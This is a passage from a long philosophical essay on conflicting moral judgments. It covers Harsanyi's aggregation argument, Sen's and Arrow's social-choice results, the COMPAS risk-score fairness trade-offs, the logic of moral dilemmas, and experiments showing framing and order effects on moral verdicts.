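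Timidity is easier to accept for one person's years than for other people's lives. If the value of lives has a ceiling, how much a rescue matters depends on how many people live elsewhere, which is the problem Cowen found with limits on utility. Beckstead and Thomas are even more doubtful about a limit on how bad things can get, since further years of torment don't seem to become less bad. Recklessness is hardly easier to accept, because they argue that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite prize, however small, above any guaranteed finite prize.

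A blog post, *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), responds that formal decision theory breaks when values are huge, and that we can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. This is reasonable advice for someone about to give away her ticket because of a calculation. But it doesn't remove the paradox, because the proof uses judgments about pairs of gambles, not expected values. A person who has never heard of decision theory can make those judgments, and she also has to decide when to stop trading.

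### One kidney and a coin

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave what many still consider the best argument for adding up welfare. It has three assumptions:

- Each person's own ranking of gambles meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so it fits a utility scale.
- The moral ranking of gambles meets the same axioms.
- If two gambles are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall.

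Harsanyi proved that the moral value of an outcome must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities. To see why, take two people, Rosa and Carl, and let W(a, b) be the moral value of an outcome that gives Rosa utility a and Carl utility b, with W(0, 0) = 0. Compare two coin tosses:

- The first gives (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails.
- The second gives (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails.

Both tosses give Rosa a half chance of a and Carl a half chance of b. The tosses are therefore equally good for each person and, by the third assumption, equally good overall, so W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b). This means each person contributes separately to the total. Similar comparisons show that this contribution is proportional to the person's utility. If we also treat Rosa and Carl alike and measure their utilities in the same units, we add the utilities up.

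The economist Peter Diamond raised an objection in 1967. Suppose a doctor has one kidney to transplant, and Rosa and Carl need it equally and would benefit equally. The outcome in which Rosa gets it is then as good as the outcome in which Carl does. Independence, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, implies that replacing an outcome in a gamble with an equally good one makes the gamble neither better nor worse. So if a coin toss decides who gets the kidney, we can replace the outcome in which Carl gets it with the one in which Rosa does. Rosa now gets the kidney however the coin lands, so tossing the coin is exactly as good as giving it to her outright. Expected total welfare is also the same in both cases. Yet the coin toss seems fairer, because it gives Carl a chance.

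Diamond kept the judgment about fairness and dropped independence for the moral ranking, but not for each person's own ranking. Harsanyi kept all his assumptions. A defender of Harsanyi can say that a coin toss may have good effects, such as preventing favouritism, but does not make the result better in itself.

John Broome and others keep both independence and the judgment about fairness by describing the outcomes more fully. If Carl loses without having had a chance, the outcome includes an unfairness to him, which we can suppose counts −0.1. Handing Rosa the kidney without a toss then scores 0.9, and tossing the coin scores 1 whoever wins. This also explains why the doctor shouldn't toss again after Rosa wins, which would be puzzling if a toss were always better than handing the kidney over. As with the needless death in Horton's case, the repair seems legitimate because people already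 cared about what it adds. But it makes Harsanyi's argument less useful to utilitarians, since the total now includes something besides how much good the kidney does.

A different idea about fairness leads people to reject the third assumption instead. Suppose two miners are trapped. One rescue plan has a 50% chance of saving both and a 50% chance of saving neither. Another will certainly save exactly one, and each miner is equally likely to be saved. Each miner has a 50% chance of living under either plan. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes might prefer the first plan, although it is no better for either miner.

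### The prude and the novel

Diamond's doctor can ignore what Rosa and Carl think, but other results are about what to do when people rank the options differently and their rankings are supposed to count. Amartya Sen published one of these results in 1970. His example was D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that had been the subject of an obscenity trial in London ten years earlier.

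There is one copy of the book. A prude would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let it corrupt his impressionable neighbour. The neighbour would enjoy reading it, but would prefer that the prude had to read it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Neighbour reads it |
| Neighbour | Prude reads it | Neighbour reads it | Nobody reads it |

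It seems that each person should decide what he himself reads. A certain book could be read by a prude, by his neighbour or by nobody. The prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so it is better that nobody reads it than that he does. The neighbour would rather read it than have nobody read it, so it is better that he reads it than that nobody does. By transitivity, it is better that the neighbour reads the book than that the prude does. But both men would rather the prude read it than the neighbour, and it seems that one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it.

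Sen thought that the last principle should sometimes give way, since the two men agree only because each wants to interfere with what the other reads. Allan Gibbard suggested instead that people can waive their rights. The prude could agree to read the book in exchange for his neighbour not reading it. Robert Nozick objected to putting rights into the ranking at all. He thought each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book, and a social ranking applies only to whatever those choices leave open. Nozick's reply seems the most natural to me, since it is odd to infer from the prude's right not to read a novel that the world is better if he doesn't. But it means that respecting everyone's rights can lead to a result that everyone likes less than an alternative.

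### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result about turning people's rankings into a single social ranking. With at least three options and a finite number of people, no method meets all these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have, and always produces a complete and transitive ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the social ranking.
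- The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting fails the first condition. Suppose three friends rank three restaurants. One ranks them A, B, C; another B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

The usual way to avoid Arrow's result is to use more information than rankings. If the friends can say how much they would enjoy each restaurant, and we can compare those amounts, we can add them up. Eckersley thinks Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems because it assumes that we can't compare different people's preferences. He also attributes the result partly to the need to give people an incentive to report their preferences honestly, although that problem belongs more directly to a later theorem by Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite.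 Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to restrict the rankings that people may have. If voters differ only in how high they want a tax to be, and each prefers rates closer to his or her favourite, majority voting never produces a cycle.

Each friend's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when we combine the rankings, so Arrow's theorem doesn't show that any one person's moral intuitions conflict. It could apply to one person if we treated her values as voters, each with its own ranking of the options. When Ana compared her promise, the food bank and her old teacher, different considerations favored different options, much as the friends do. But she can usually say which consideration is stronger and by roughly how much, and Arrow's method leaves out that information.

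### Can a risk score be fair to two groups?

American courts use scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined one of these scores, COMPAS, using records from Broward County, Florida. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, COMPAS's maker, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants reoffended in each. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that both sides were right about the numbers, and that no useful adjustment of the score could have satisfied them.

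She relates four quantities: the base rate p, which is the share of a group that reoffends; the precision, which is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend; the miss rate, which is the share of reoffenders rated low risk; and the false-positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk. For any group,

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

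If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. For example, if precision is 80 percent and the miss rate is 30 percent in both groups, a group with a base rate of 50 percent has a false-positive rate of 17.5 percent, while a group with a base rate of 20 percent has one of about 4.4 percent.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
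|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 1,000 | 400 |
| Reoffend, rated high risk | 700 | 280 |
| Don't reoffend, rated high risk | 175 | 70 |
| False-positive rate | 175/1,000 = 17.5% | 70/1,600 ≈ 4.4% |

A harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to be rated high-risk as a harmless person in the second. We could lower the first group's false positive rate to 4.4 percent and keep the precision at 80 percent, but only by raising its miss rate to 82.5 percent. In the Broward County data, the base rates of reoffending were 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

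*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that are probabilities, using three conditions. Within each group, every score should match the share of people with that score who reoffend, so 30 percent of those with a score of 0.3 should reoffend. Reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should non-reoffenders.

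The first condition implies that a group's average score equals its base rate, p. If r is the average score of reoffenders and n that of non-reoffenders, then p = p × r + (1 − p) × n, or p(1 − r) = (1 − p)n. A base rate of 50 percent gives 1 − r = n, and a base rate of 20 percent gives 1 − r = 4n. The other two conditions require r and n to be the same in both groups, so both equations can hold only if n = 0 and r = 1. The three conditions are therefore compatible only when prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

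They don't recommend dropping any particular condition. The philosopher Brian Hedden has argued that fairness does not require equal error rates. In a simplified version of his example, everyone holds a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads, either 80 or 20 percent, and we predict heads only for the 80 percent coins. One room has ten coins of each kind. Another has five coins at 80 percent and fifteen at 20. If the coins land heads as often as their labels suggest, ten people in the first room get tails, and we wrongly predicted heads for two of them. In the second room thirteen people get tails, and we wrongly predicted heads for one. The false-positive rates are 20 percent and about 8 percent, yet we treated nobody unfairly, since we made the same prediction for every coin with the same label.

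I find this persuasive for coins, but defendants don't come with reliable labels, and arrest records may partly reflect where the police look. The consequences of a mistake also matter. If a high-risk rating adds twelve months to a sentence, people who would never have reoffended serve an average of 2.1 extra months in the first group of the table and about half a month in the second. Chouldechova stresses that a score can meet a statistical test of fairness and still have unjust effects, depending on how courts use it. A court worried about those effects could stop adding the twelve months, which would help people in both groups more than choosing between two definitions of fairness.

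### Whose judgments conflict?

Sen's and Arrow's results concern conflicts between people who rank the options differently. If the prude and his neighbour agreed about the novel, or the three friends agreed about restaurants, there would be no conflict. Someone who thinks all of Arrow's conditions are essential to a fair vote has inconsistent principles about voting, but her judgments about what is right or wrong may still be consistent with each other.

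The other conflicts can arise within one person. Temkin's audience gave both answers about pain, and the same person can want to accept each of the devil's trades and be horrified by the result. Rosa and Carl both want the kidney, but Diamond's conflict is between two of the doctor's beliefs, that a toss is fairer and that independence holds. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed in public, but a judge who finds both of their tests convincing faces the same conflict herself. She could satisfy both tests if the two groups reoffended at the same rate, whereas no discovery about pain would make Temkin's three premises consistent.

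## Do moral dilemmas show that moral requirements are inconsistent?

A person may rank every outcome consistently and still seem to have conflicting duties. She faces a moral dilemma if she ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both. In the best-known example, from Jean-Paul Sartre, a student wanted to join the Free French forces, partly to avenge his brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. But the student lived with his mother and was her only consolation. He believed he had a duty to fight and a duty to stay with her.

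Many hard choices are not dilemmas. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether you should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has since gone out of his mind. You have some duty to return it, but the duty to protect people from harm clearly overrides that one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* therefore counts a conflict as a dilemma only if neither requirement overrides the other. Sartre's student may not meet this condition. Perhaps he ought to go if he would make a real difference to the war and ought to stay if he wouldn't. One duty would then override the other, even though he can't tell which.

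Ignorance is less likely to explain an apparent dilemma when the same duty applies twice. Suppose identical twins are drowning equally far from Maya, and she has time to reach only one. She knows everything relevant, and neither duty overrides the other, because both are the duty to save a drowning child.

Under the stricter definition in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (Sayre-McCord, 2013), a person in a genuine dilemma acts wrongly whatever she does, and her act warrants blame or guilt. Sayre-McCord points out that the less we mean by "wrong", the less it matters whether dilemmas exist.

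### Two ways to reach a contradiction

"Maya ought to save Leo" and "Maya ought to save Max" don't contradict each other, even though she can't do both. What contradicts the first is "it is not the case that Maya ought to save Leo", and nobody has claimed that. To get a contradiction, we need principles about how "ought" works. The usual derivation adds two, at steps 4 and 6:

1. Maya ought to save Leo.
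2. Maya ought to save Max.
3. She cannot save both.
4. If a person ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both. (This is called agglomeration.)
5. So Maya ought to save both, from 1, 2 and 4.
6. If a person ought to do something, she can do it. ("Ought" implies "can".)
7. So it is not the case that Maya ought to save both, from 3 and 6.

Steps 5 and 7 contradict each other. Another derivation starts from the same three claims but uses different principles:

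4. If a person ought to do something, and doing it necessarily involves something else, she ought to do that other thing too.
5. Saving Max necessarily involves leaving Leo, so Maya ought to leave Leo.
6. No act is both required and forbidden.
7. Saving Leo is required, so it is not forbidden. That means it is not the case that Maya ought to leave Leo.

Most of the debate has been about agglomeration and "ought implies can", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principles in the second derivation are harder to give up. The claim that no act is both required and forbidden follows from two principles that sound like definitions: whatever is required is permissible, and an act is permissible if and only if it isn't forbidden. The logician E. J. Lemmon, who believed that moral dilemmas exist, wrote in 1965 that a logic of obligation without this claim would contain only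 truisms and paradoxes.

### Which premise is false?

Lemmon and Roger Trigg thought that dilemmas refute the principle that "ought" implies "can". There are other reasons to doubt it. Suppose Ana borrows Ben's van, promises to return it by noon, and drives it into a lake at eleven. She can no longer return it on time, but it still sounds right to say that she ought to. However, Ana's inability is her own fault, while Maya did nothing to cause her own situation. Someone could also say that what Ana ought to have done was keep the van out of the lake.

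Bernard Williams, whose 1965 essay *Ethical consistency* began much of this debate, rejected agglomeration, as did Bas van Fraassen in 1973. Some evaluations clearly don't agglomerate. For example, a doctor can advise either of two painkillers and still warn you not to take both. But we often need to combine duties. If Ana ought to visit or phone her mother, and has promised a friend to stay off the phone, she can combine the two requirements and conclude that she ought to visit. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, calls Williams's blanket rejection "too crude" for its purpose and makes agglomeration depend on whether "ought implies can" holds for the combined act. Ana's inference then holds because she can both stay off the phone and visit, but step 5 of the first derivation fails because Maya can't save both twins.

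This doesn't affect the second derivation. Defenders of dilemmas commonly answer it by denying that we ought to do whatever our duties involve. They can cite the Good Samaritan paradox, in which a passer-by ought to help a man whom thieves have robbed. Helping a robbery victim necessarily involves there having been a robbery, so the principle seems to imply that there ought to have been one. The paradox shows that the principle needs a restriction, but it may not help them with Maya's case. The robbery was somebody else's past act, whereas leaving Leo is part of what Maya does when she swims to Max. A principle limited to a person's own present conduct would avoid the paradox and still produce the contradiction.

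The remaining option is to deny that there are dilemmas. McConnell (1978) concluded in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* that an adequate moral theory must rule them out, and Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman also reject them. On Zimmerman's view, someone in Maya's position ought to save one child or the other, but she has no duty to save Leo in particular or Max in particular, so the first two premises are false. This seems right, since hardly anyone would say that Maya does wrong whichever twin she saves. Similarly, few people think that someone who can afford to support only one good charity does wrong by not supporting the others.

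The same answer is harder to accept in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses, he will kill both. Unlike Maya, who seems required to do two things, Sophie has only options that seem forbidden. It is terrible to say that she ought to pick one of her children, but it may still be true, because otherwise both will die. If cases like this one are the only reason defenders of dilemmas have to doubt the principles, the argument ends in a standoff.

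Bohse (2005), in *A Paraconsistent Solution to the Problem of Moral Dilemmas*, keeps both the dilemmas and the principles. She accepts the contradiction and uses paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other claim. Even so, a contradiction in morality is a drastic conclusion to draw from the fact that a swimmer can't be in two places at once.

### Rules that everyone could obey in a luckier world

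The American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus thought that dilemmas are real but don't make a moral code inconsistent. In 1980 she proposed that a set of rules is consistent if, in some possible world, people can obey all of them in every situation that arises there. Greenspan (1983) describes her example of a doctor who ought to save each of two equally needy patients but can't save both. In a world where patients never needed him at the same moment, he could always obey the rule "save every patient you can." Marcus therefore attributes the conflict to the circumstances.

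Rules can pass Marcus's test for consistency and still conflict in the actual world. A criminal defence lawyer must keep her clients' secrets, but she must also be candid with the court, which on one account includes reporting a client's perjury. She could always do both if no client ever lied under oath. Or suppose a town's only doctor must see every patient on arrival and must never leave a patient before finishing the treatment. In any realistic town, two people will eventually fall ill at once. Marcus's test counts both sets of rules as consistent because each could always be followed in some possible world. They may be bad rules, but it seems fair to call them impractical rather than contradictory.

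Taken literally, though, the test is too easy to pass. "If someone is drowning, rescue them" and "if someone is drowning, don't rescue them" can both be obeyed in a world with no water. We could require that the rules apply at least once in the world where we test them. The two rules about drowning would then fail, because anyone who came across a drowning person would have to break one of them. The doctor's rules would still pass, since he could follow both if his patients came one at a time.

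Even the improved test shows only that Maya's rule doesn't contradict itself. The derivations combine principles about "ought" with the judgment that she ought to save each twin in her actual circumstances. Those claims can't all be true, even if she could save both twins in luckier circumstances, so Marcus still has to reject one of the principles.

The test distinguishes between some of the earlier impossibility results. ProPublica's and Northpointe's standards pass it, because they conflict only when the two groups reoffend at different rates. The conditions on populations are about how possible worlds compare with each other, so they would conflict whichever world we lived in.

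Marcus concluded from dilemmas that we have a further duty to arrange our lives and institutions so that our other duties conflict less often. Alan Donagan denied that the world could force a dilemma on an innocent person, but he accepted that people can create their own, for instance by knowingly making two incompatible promises. He thought this revealed no deep flaw in moral theory, since we can expect things to go wrong once someone has broken the rules.

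### Ross's provisional duties

W. D. Ross would say that Sartre's student has two provisional, or *prima facie*, duties, only one of which binds him. Each counts in favour of an act and would settle the matter if nothing opposed it. When two conflict, the weightier one becomes the person's actual duty, even if he can't tell which it is. Neither derivation is then sound, because at least one of its first two premises is true only of a provisional duty. The student can have a reason to go and a reason to stay without having a reason to do both.

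Ross doubted that we could list the duties in a fixed order of importance. The duty to prevent harm outweighs the duty to keep a promise when the harm is an attack by an armed madman, but not when it is a stubbed toe and the promise is solemn. *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014) notes that theories usually settle conflicts by ranking their principles, giving them weights or adding an explicit decision procedure, and argues that a coherent theory must be able to settle every conflict. By that standard, Ross's reliance on judgment makes his theory incomplete but not contradictory.

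### Does regret show that someone did wrong?

The student will feel guilty about leaving his mother if he joins the Free French, and about not fighting if he stays. In *Moral dilemmas*, Nair (2015) summarizes the argument that this reveals a real dilemma, because guilt is appropriate only if a person ought to have acted differently, and in some difficult choices it is appropriate whatever the person does. On Ross's view, the outweighed duty never bound the student, so it is hard to see why guilt would be appropriate.

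Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and of desire. When you discover that two of your beliefs can't both be true and settle on one, you stop believing the other. A desire you don't act on can survive as regret for what you missed. Williams thought moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire, since the moral claim you don't act on can remain after you have decided. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason.

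McConnell and Conee replied that the argument from guilt assumes its conclusion. Both sides agree that the student should feel bad. But guilt includes the belief that one has done wrong, and whether the student has done wrong is what is in dispute. He might appropriately feel regret instead, which includes no such belief and can be just as intense. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic will bitterly regret the pain she causes, though she has done nothing wrong.

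A duty to make amends also doesn't show that someone did wrong. Ross thought that a person who breaks a minor promise so that he can help someone in need should make it up to the person he let down. A coach who rightly picks Agnes over Belinda for the team might still spend time encouraging Belinda and giving her tips.

Even guilt may be poor evidence of a moral dilemma. In one of McConnell's examples, Bill is driving carefully when a boy on a sled, whom he could not have seen, slides under his car and dies. We would find it chilling if Bill calmly said that it wasn't his fault and that he owed the parents nothing, although he would be right about the fault. People who cause terrible harm tend to feel guilty whether or not they did wrong. Sophie's guilt therefore fits equally well with the view that she faced a dilemma and the view that she did the best she could in a horrific situation.

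### What an objective function does with a dilemma

With a finite list of options, some option always has the highest score, or several tie for it. A rule that makes the top-scoring options permissible therefore never implies that every option is wrong, as Brown's condition against dilemmas requires. If each death scores −100, Maya's options look like this:

| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| Save Leo | −100 |
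| Save Max | −100 |
| Save neither | −200 |

She may save either twin and must not stand by, which is what Zimmerman recommends.

Now suppose she is choosing between two equally good slices of cake. Each slice is worth 1, and getting neither is worth 0. If we add 200 to each score in the table and divide by 100, the scores for the drowning case also become 1, 1 and 0. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, we can't tell a tragic choice from a trivial one by the scores within that choice alone.

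A single function that covers both situations restores much of what seems to be missing. It will rank every outcome in which a twin drowns far below every outcome in which Maya misses out on cake. It can also recommend avoiding such conflicts, as Marcus did. Suppose a pool with one lifeguard has a one-in-1,000 chance each year that two children will be drowning at once and one will die. If a death counts as a loss of 100, the expected loss is 0.1 a year, and a second lifeguard is worth hiring if she costs less than that on the same scale.

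A function can also represent duties to make amends. In *Semantic analyses for dyadic deontic logic*, David Lewis describes duties that arise only after something has gone wrong. It would be best if nobody robbed you, but if someone has, the best remaining possibilities include some in which you get help. If Ana misses a promised lunch with a friend to save a car crash victim, the best outcomes still open to her may be those in which she calls to explain. This works only if the description of the outcome includes the broken promise.

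The function doesn't represent whether Maya wronged the twin she didn't save. One person may think she faced a tie and another that she faced a dilemma, yet the same scores could represent how both think she should choose. We could add a separate rule that any act scoring below some threshold is wrong. Every option could then be wrong, and Maya could still pick the best. The political philosopher Michael Walzer takes a similar view of politicians. He thinks the good of the community sometimes requires them to do wrong, and that they should then do it. But if calling an act "wrong" means that Maya ought not to do it, the contradictions return. If it means only that she owes someone an explanation, Ross could agree.

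### Can logic keep the losing duty?

Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, rules out dilemmas. Van Fraassen, in *The Logic of Conditional Obligation*, traces it to the idea that what ought to be the case is whatever is the case in any ideal situation. There is no situation in which Maya saves both twins, so this logic can't require her to save each of them. In 1973, he attacked what he called the axiological thesis, which ties what ought to be to what is better. As *On the Non-Neutrality of Deontic Logic* reconstructs his argument, the thesis excludes unresolvable conflicts, but believing in such conflicts is a tenable ethical position, which a logic of obligation should not exclude. The same work says that deriving duties from an ordering amounts to accepting the thesis. If so, anyone who derives duties from an objective function has already assumed that there are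 no unresolvable conflicts.

A logic that allows moral conflicts must keep a conflict from implying that we ought to do almost anything. Combining duties only when a person can fulfil both does not prevent this if we also keep the principle that we ought to do whatever our duties involve. Suppose Maya ought to save Leo and ought to save Max, but can't save both. If she saves Leo, then it is true that she saves Leo or steals a car, so she ought to do one or the other. Saving Max involves leaving Leo, so she also ought to leave Leo. She can leave Leo and steal a car, so these two duties combine, and she ought to steal a car. The same argument works for almost any other act.

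Van Fraassen's solution was to list the original requirements and find the largest groups of them that a person can fulfil together. Something ought to be done if it follows from at least one of these groups, and we never combine conclusions from different groups. Suppose Maya should also call an ambulance, which she can do whichever twin she rescues. Then one group is to save Leo and call, and the other is to save Max and call.

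| Maya ought to... | Follows from at least one group | Follows from every group |
|---|---|---|
| Save Leo | Yes | No |
| Save Max | Yes | No |
| Save Leo or Max | Yes | Yes |
| Call an ambulance | Yes | Yes |
| Save both | No | No |
| Steal a car | No | No |

Ana's conclusion that she ought to visit her mother still follows, because she can fulfil both of the requirements behind it.

In *Moral dilemmas and nonmonotonic logic*, Horty developed van Fraassen's proposal using logics in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. The review of *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes two ways that Horty's later book derives duties from reasons. In the first, something is a duty if at least one acceptable set of conclusions supports it, so duties can conflict. The second, more cautious way corresponds to the table's last column, where Maya's only duties are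 to save one twin or the other and to call, as in Zimmerman's view. The two columns therefore show how much of the dispute depends on what it takes for a requirement to count as a duty.

Neither column settles whether Sartre's student should stay with his mother or go to war. In the first, he ought to go and he ought to stay, and in the second, he ought to do one or the other. An objective function would give him an answer, but only after someone had decided how the two duties compare. Thomas Nagel thought that some conflicts can't be resolved because their sources of value can't always be compared. If the student used a function to choose, he could also keep a list of the duties each option would break, which would remind him to write home if he left. Matchett (2011), in *Ethics, Logical Consistency, and Practical Deliberation*, argues that even the most sophisticated deontic logic will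 overlook much of everyday moral reasoning. Someone who took both duties seriously might ask a neighbour whether his mother could move in with her, but no logic or function can recommend that option until somebody thinks of it.

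## How consistent are people's moral judgments in experiments?

Psychologists have tested moral judgments on thousands of people, which is a better check on what people think than a philosopher's own reactions or a show of hands like Temkin's. Some results suggest that people's moral judgments can depend on the wording of the question or the order of the cases. Others suggest that people weigh lives against each other more consistently than most philosophers would expect.

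### Two hundred saved or four hundred dead

In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the first programme. Another 155 students chose between the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. They read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of them chose the first programme.

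Psychologists call this a framing effect. In 2014 a project called Many Labs repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the effect again, at roughly half its original size. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave similar problems to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble when they read about deaths and 32 percent when they read about lives saved. For the others, the figures were 83 and 43 percent.

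The two wordings may not mean the same thing. The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that people naturally read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 will die". On that reading, the sure option is better in the first version than in the second, so it is not irrational to choose it only in the first. When Mandel added the word "exactly", the effect disappeared. But Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson had also added "exactly" in their own test, and their participants showed the usual effect.

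Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that their participants were simply reading the numbers as minimums, as Mandel suggests. Each participant answered two problems, one about deaths and one about lives saved, and the wording had a weaker effect on the second problem. If Mandel's explanation were right, the wording should have mattered as much the second time. Philosophers who knew about framing effects should also have realised that the numbers were exact, but the effect was no smaller among them.

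The disease problem may exaggerate how easily wording changes people's minds. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the number of lives saved has no reason to prefer either, and even a small effect of wording can decide their choice. It would be more worrying if the wording led people to let 400 die when they could have saved everyone for certain.

### Which trolley comes first?

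In the Switch version of the trolley problem, you can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push version, you can save the five only by pushing someone off a footbridge into its path. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave both cases to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Among the philosophers, 54 percent rated the two acts equally good or bad when they read Switch first, compared with 73 percent when they read Push first. The order made about as much difference to the other two groups.

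The reason is that order affects judgments about Switch much more than judgments about Push. In the later study with 1,418 people, participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when they read it first and 4.2 when they read it second. The midpoint is 4, so the average moved from slightly good to slightly bad. Push averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. People who have just condemned the push seem to bring their judgment of the switch into line with it, while people who have approved of the switch still judge the push to be bad. If so, their answers depend on the order partly because they want to be consistent.

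In the later study, neither careful thought nor expertise reduced the effect of order. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order affected their answers just as much. It also had just as large an effect on philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion on the trolley problem before the experiment. Among professors who specialise in ethics, 26 percent rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56 percent when it came second.

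The order in which philosophers read the cases may even affect which principles they accept. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that he and Cushman asked philosophers about the doctrine of double effect, on which it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine would explain why pushing is worse than switching. Sixty-two percent of the philosophers who had read Switch first accepted it, compared with 46 percent of those who had read Push first. The gap grew to 70 versus 28 percent when the experimenters also arranged a second pair of cases, about luck, to shift opinions in the same direction.

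This result did not replicate in the later study, where 59 percent of philosophers accepted the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62 percent after reading it second. But only 66 of them answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few to rule out the earlier effect. So the evidence that order changes verdicts about Switch is good, but the evidence that it changes anyone's principles is much weaker.

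In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a preregistered study, Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five framing effects. In one case, a man on a pier can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and toward a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should do it when the question ended with the five being saved than when it ended with the fisherman being killed. The wording had no clear effect on philosophers, who showed a clear framing effect only in a version of the disease problem. Across all five cases, however, the difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance, so the study doesn't clearly show an advantage for expertise.

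### How often would a different wording change the verdict?

It is much easier to show that wording has some effect on moral judgments than to show that it changes many of them. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, suggests measuring the size of the effect by the difference between the percentages of participants who give a particular verdict under each version. One of her examples comes from a 1996 study by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron. Nick is selling a car from a year when a factory defect made a third of the cars break down early, and he lies to the buyer about the year. The buyer is a stranger in one case and a friend in the other. Among participants who read the stranger case first, 88 percent thought lying to the friend was worse, compared with 66 percent of those who read the friend case first. Demaree-Cotton concludes that a randomly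 chosen participant had a 22 percent chance of giving a different verdict if the order had been different.

The same subtraction works for the other studies.

| Verdict | One version | Other version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a friend is worse than lying to a stranger | 88% (stranger first) | 66% (friend first) | 22 |
| Pushing and switching are equally good or bad | 45% (Push first) | 24% (Switch first) | 21 |
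| Choose the gamble (philosophers) | 79% (deaths) | 32% (lives saved) | 47 |
| Choose the sure option (Tversky and Kahneman) | 72% (lives saved) | 22% (deaths) | 50 |

These differences are the minimum share of people whose verdicts depended on the order. In Nick's case, 12 percent of people denied that the lie was worse in one order and 34 percent denied it in the other. If everyone in the smaller group would also have denied it in the other order, only 22 percent would have changed their verdict. If nobody in that group would have, 12 + 34 = 46 percent would have changed it, some in each direction. Nobody can tell where the true figure lies in this range from an experiment in which each person sees only one order.

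Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, gave the same people both versions of four kinds of moral question. They concluded that their results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. With this method, people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would hide some of the framing effect.

A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, gives a broader estimate. McDonald (2021) and colleagues combined 146 experiments in which the wording stressed either good or bad outcomes, with almost 50,000 participants in total. The average effect was d = 0.50, where d is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and correcting for this reduced d to 0.22. If you picked one person at random from each group,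 the one who had read the more favourable wording would give the more favourable answer about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if wording made no difference. (This assumes that answers follow a bell curve.)

Philosophers disagree about how serious this inconsistency is. Joshua May has argued that framing changes only a minority of moral judgments, and only slightly. *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019) disputes his estimates and argues that framing would be a problem even if he were right. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, notes that wording can change how strongly something seems wrong even when it doesn't change the verdict. For example, people condemned Push in both orders, but slightly less firmly when it came second. Such shifts in strength matter when choosing the size of a penalty like Dan's.

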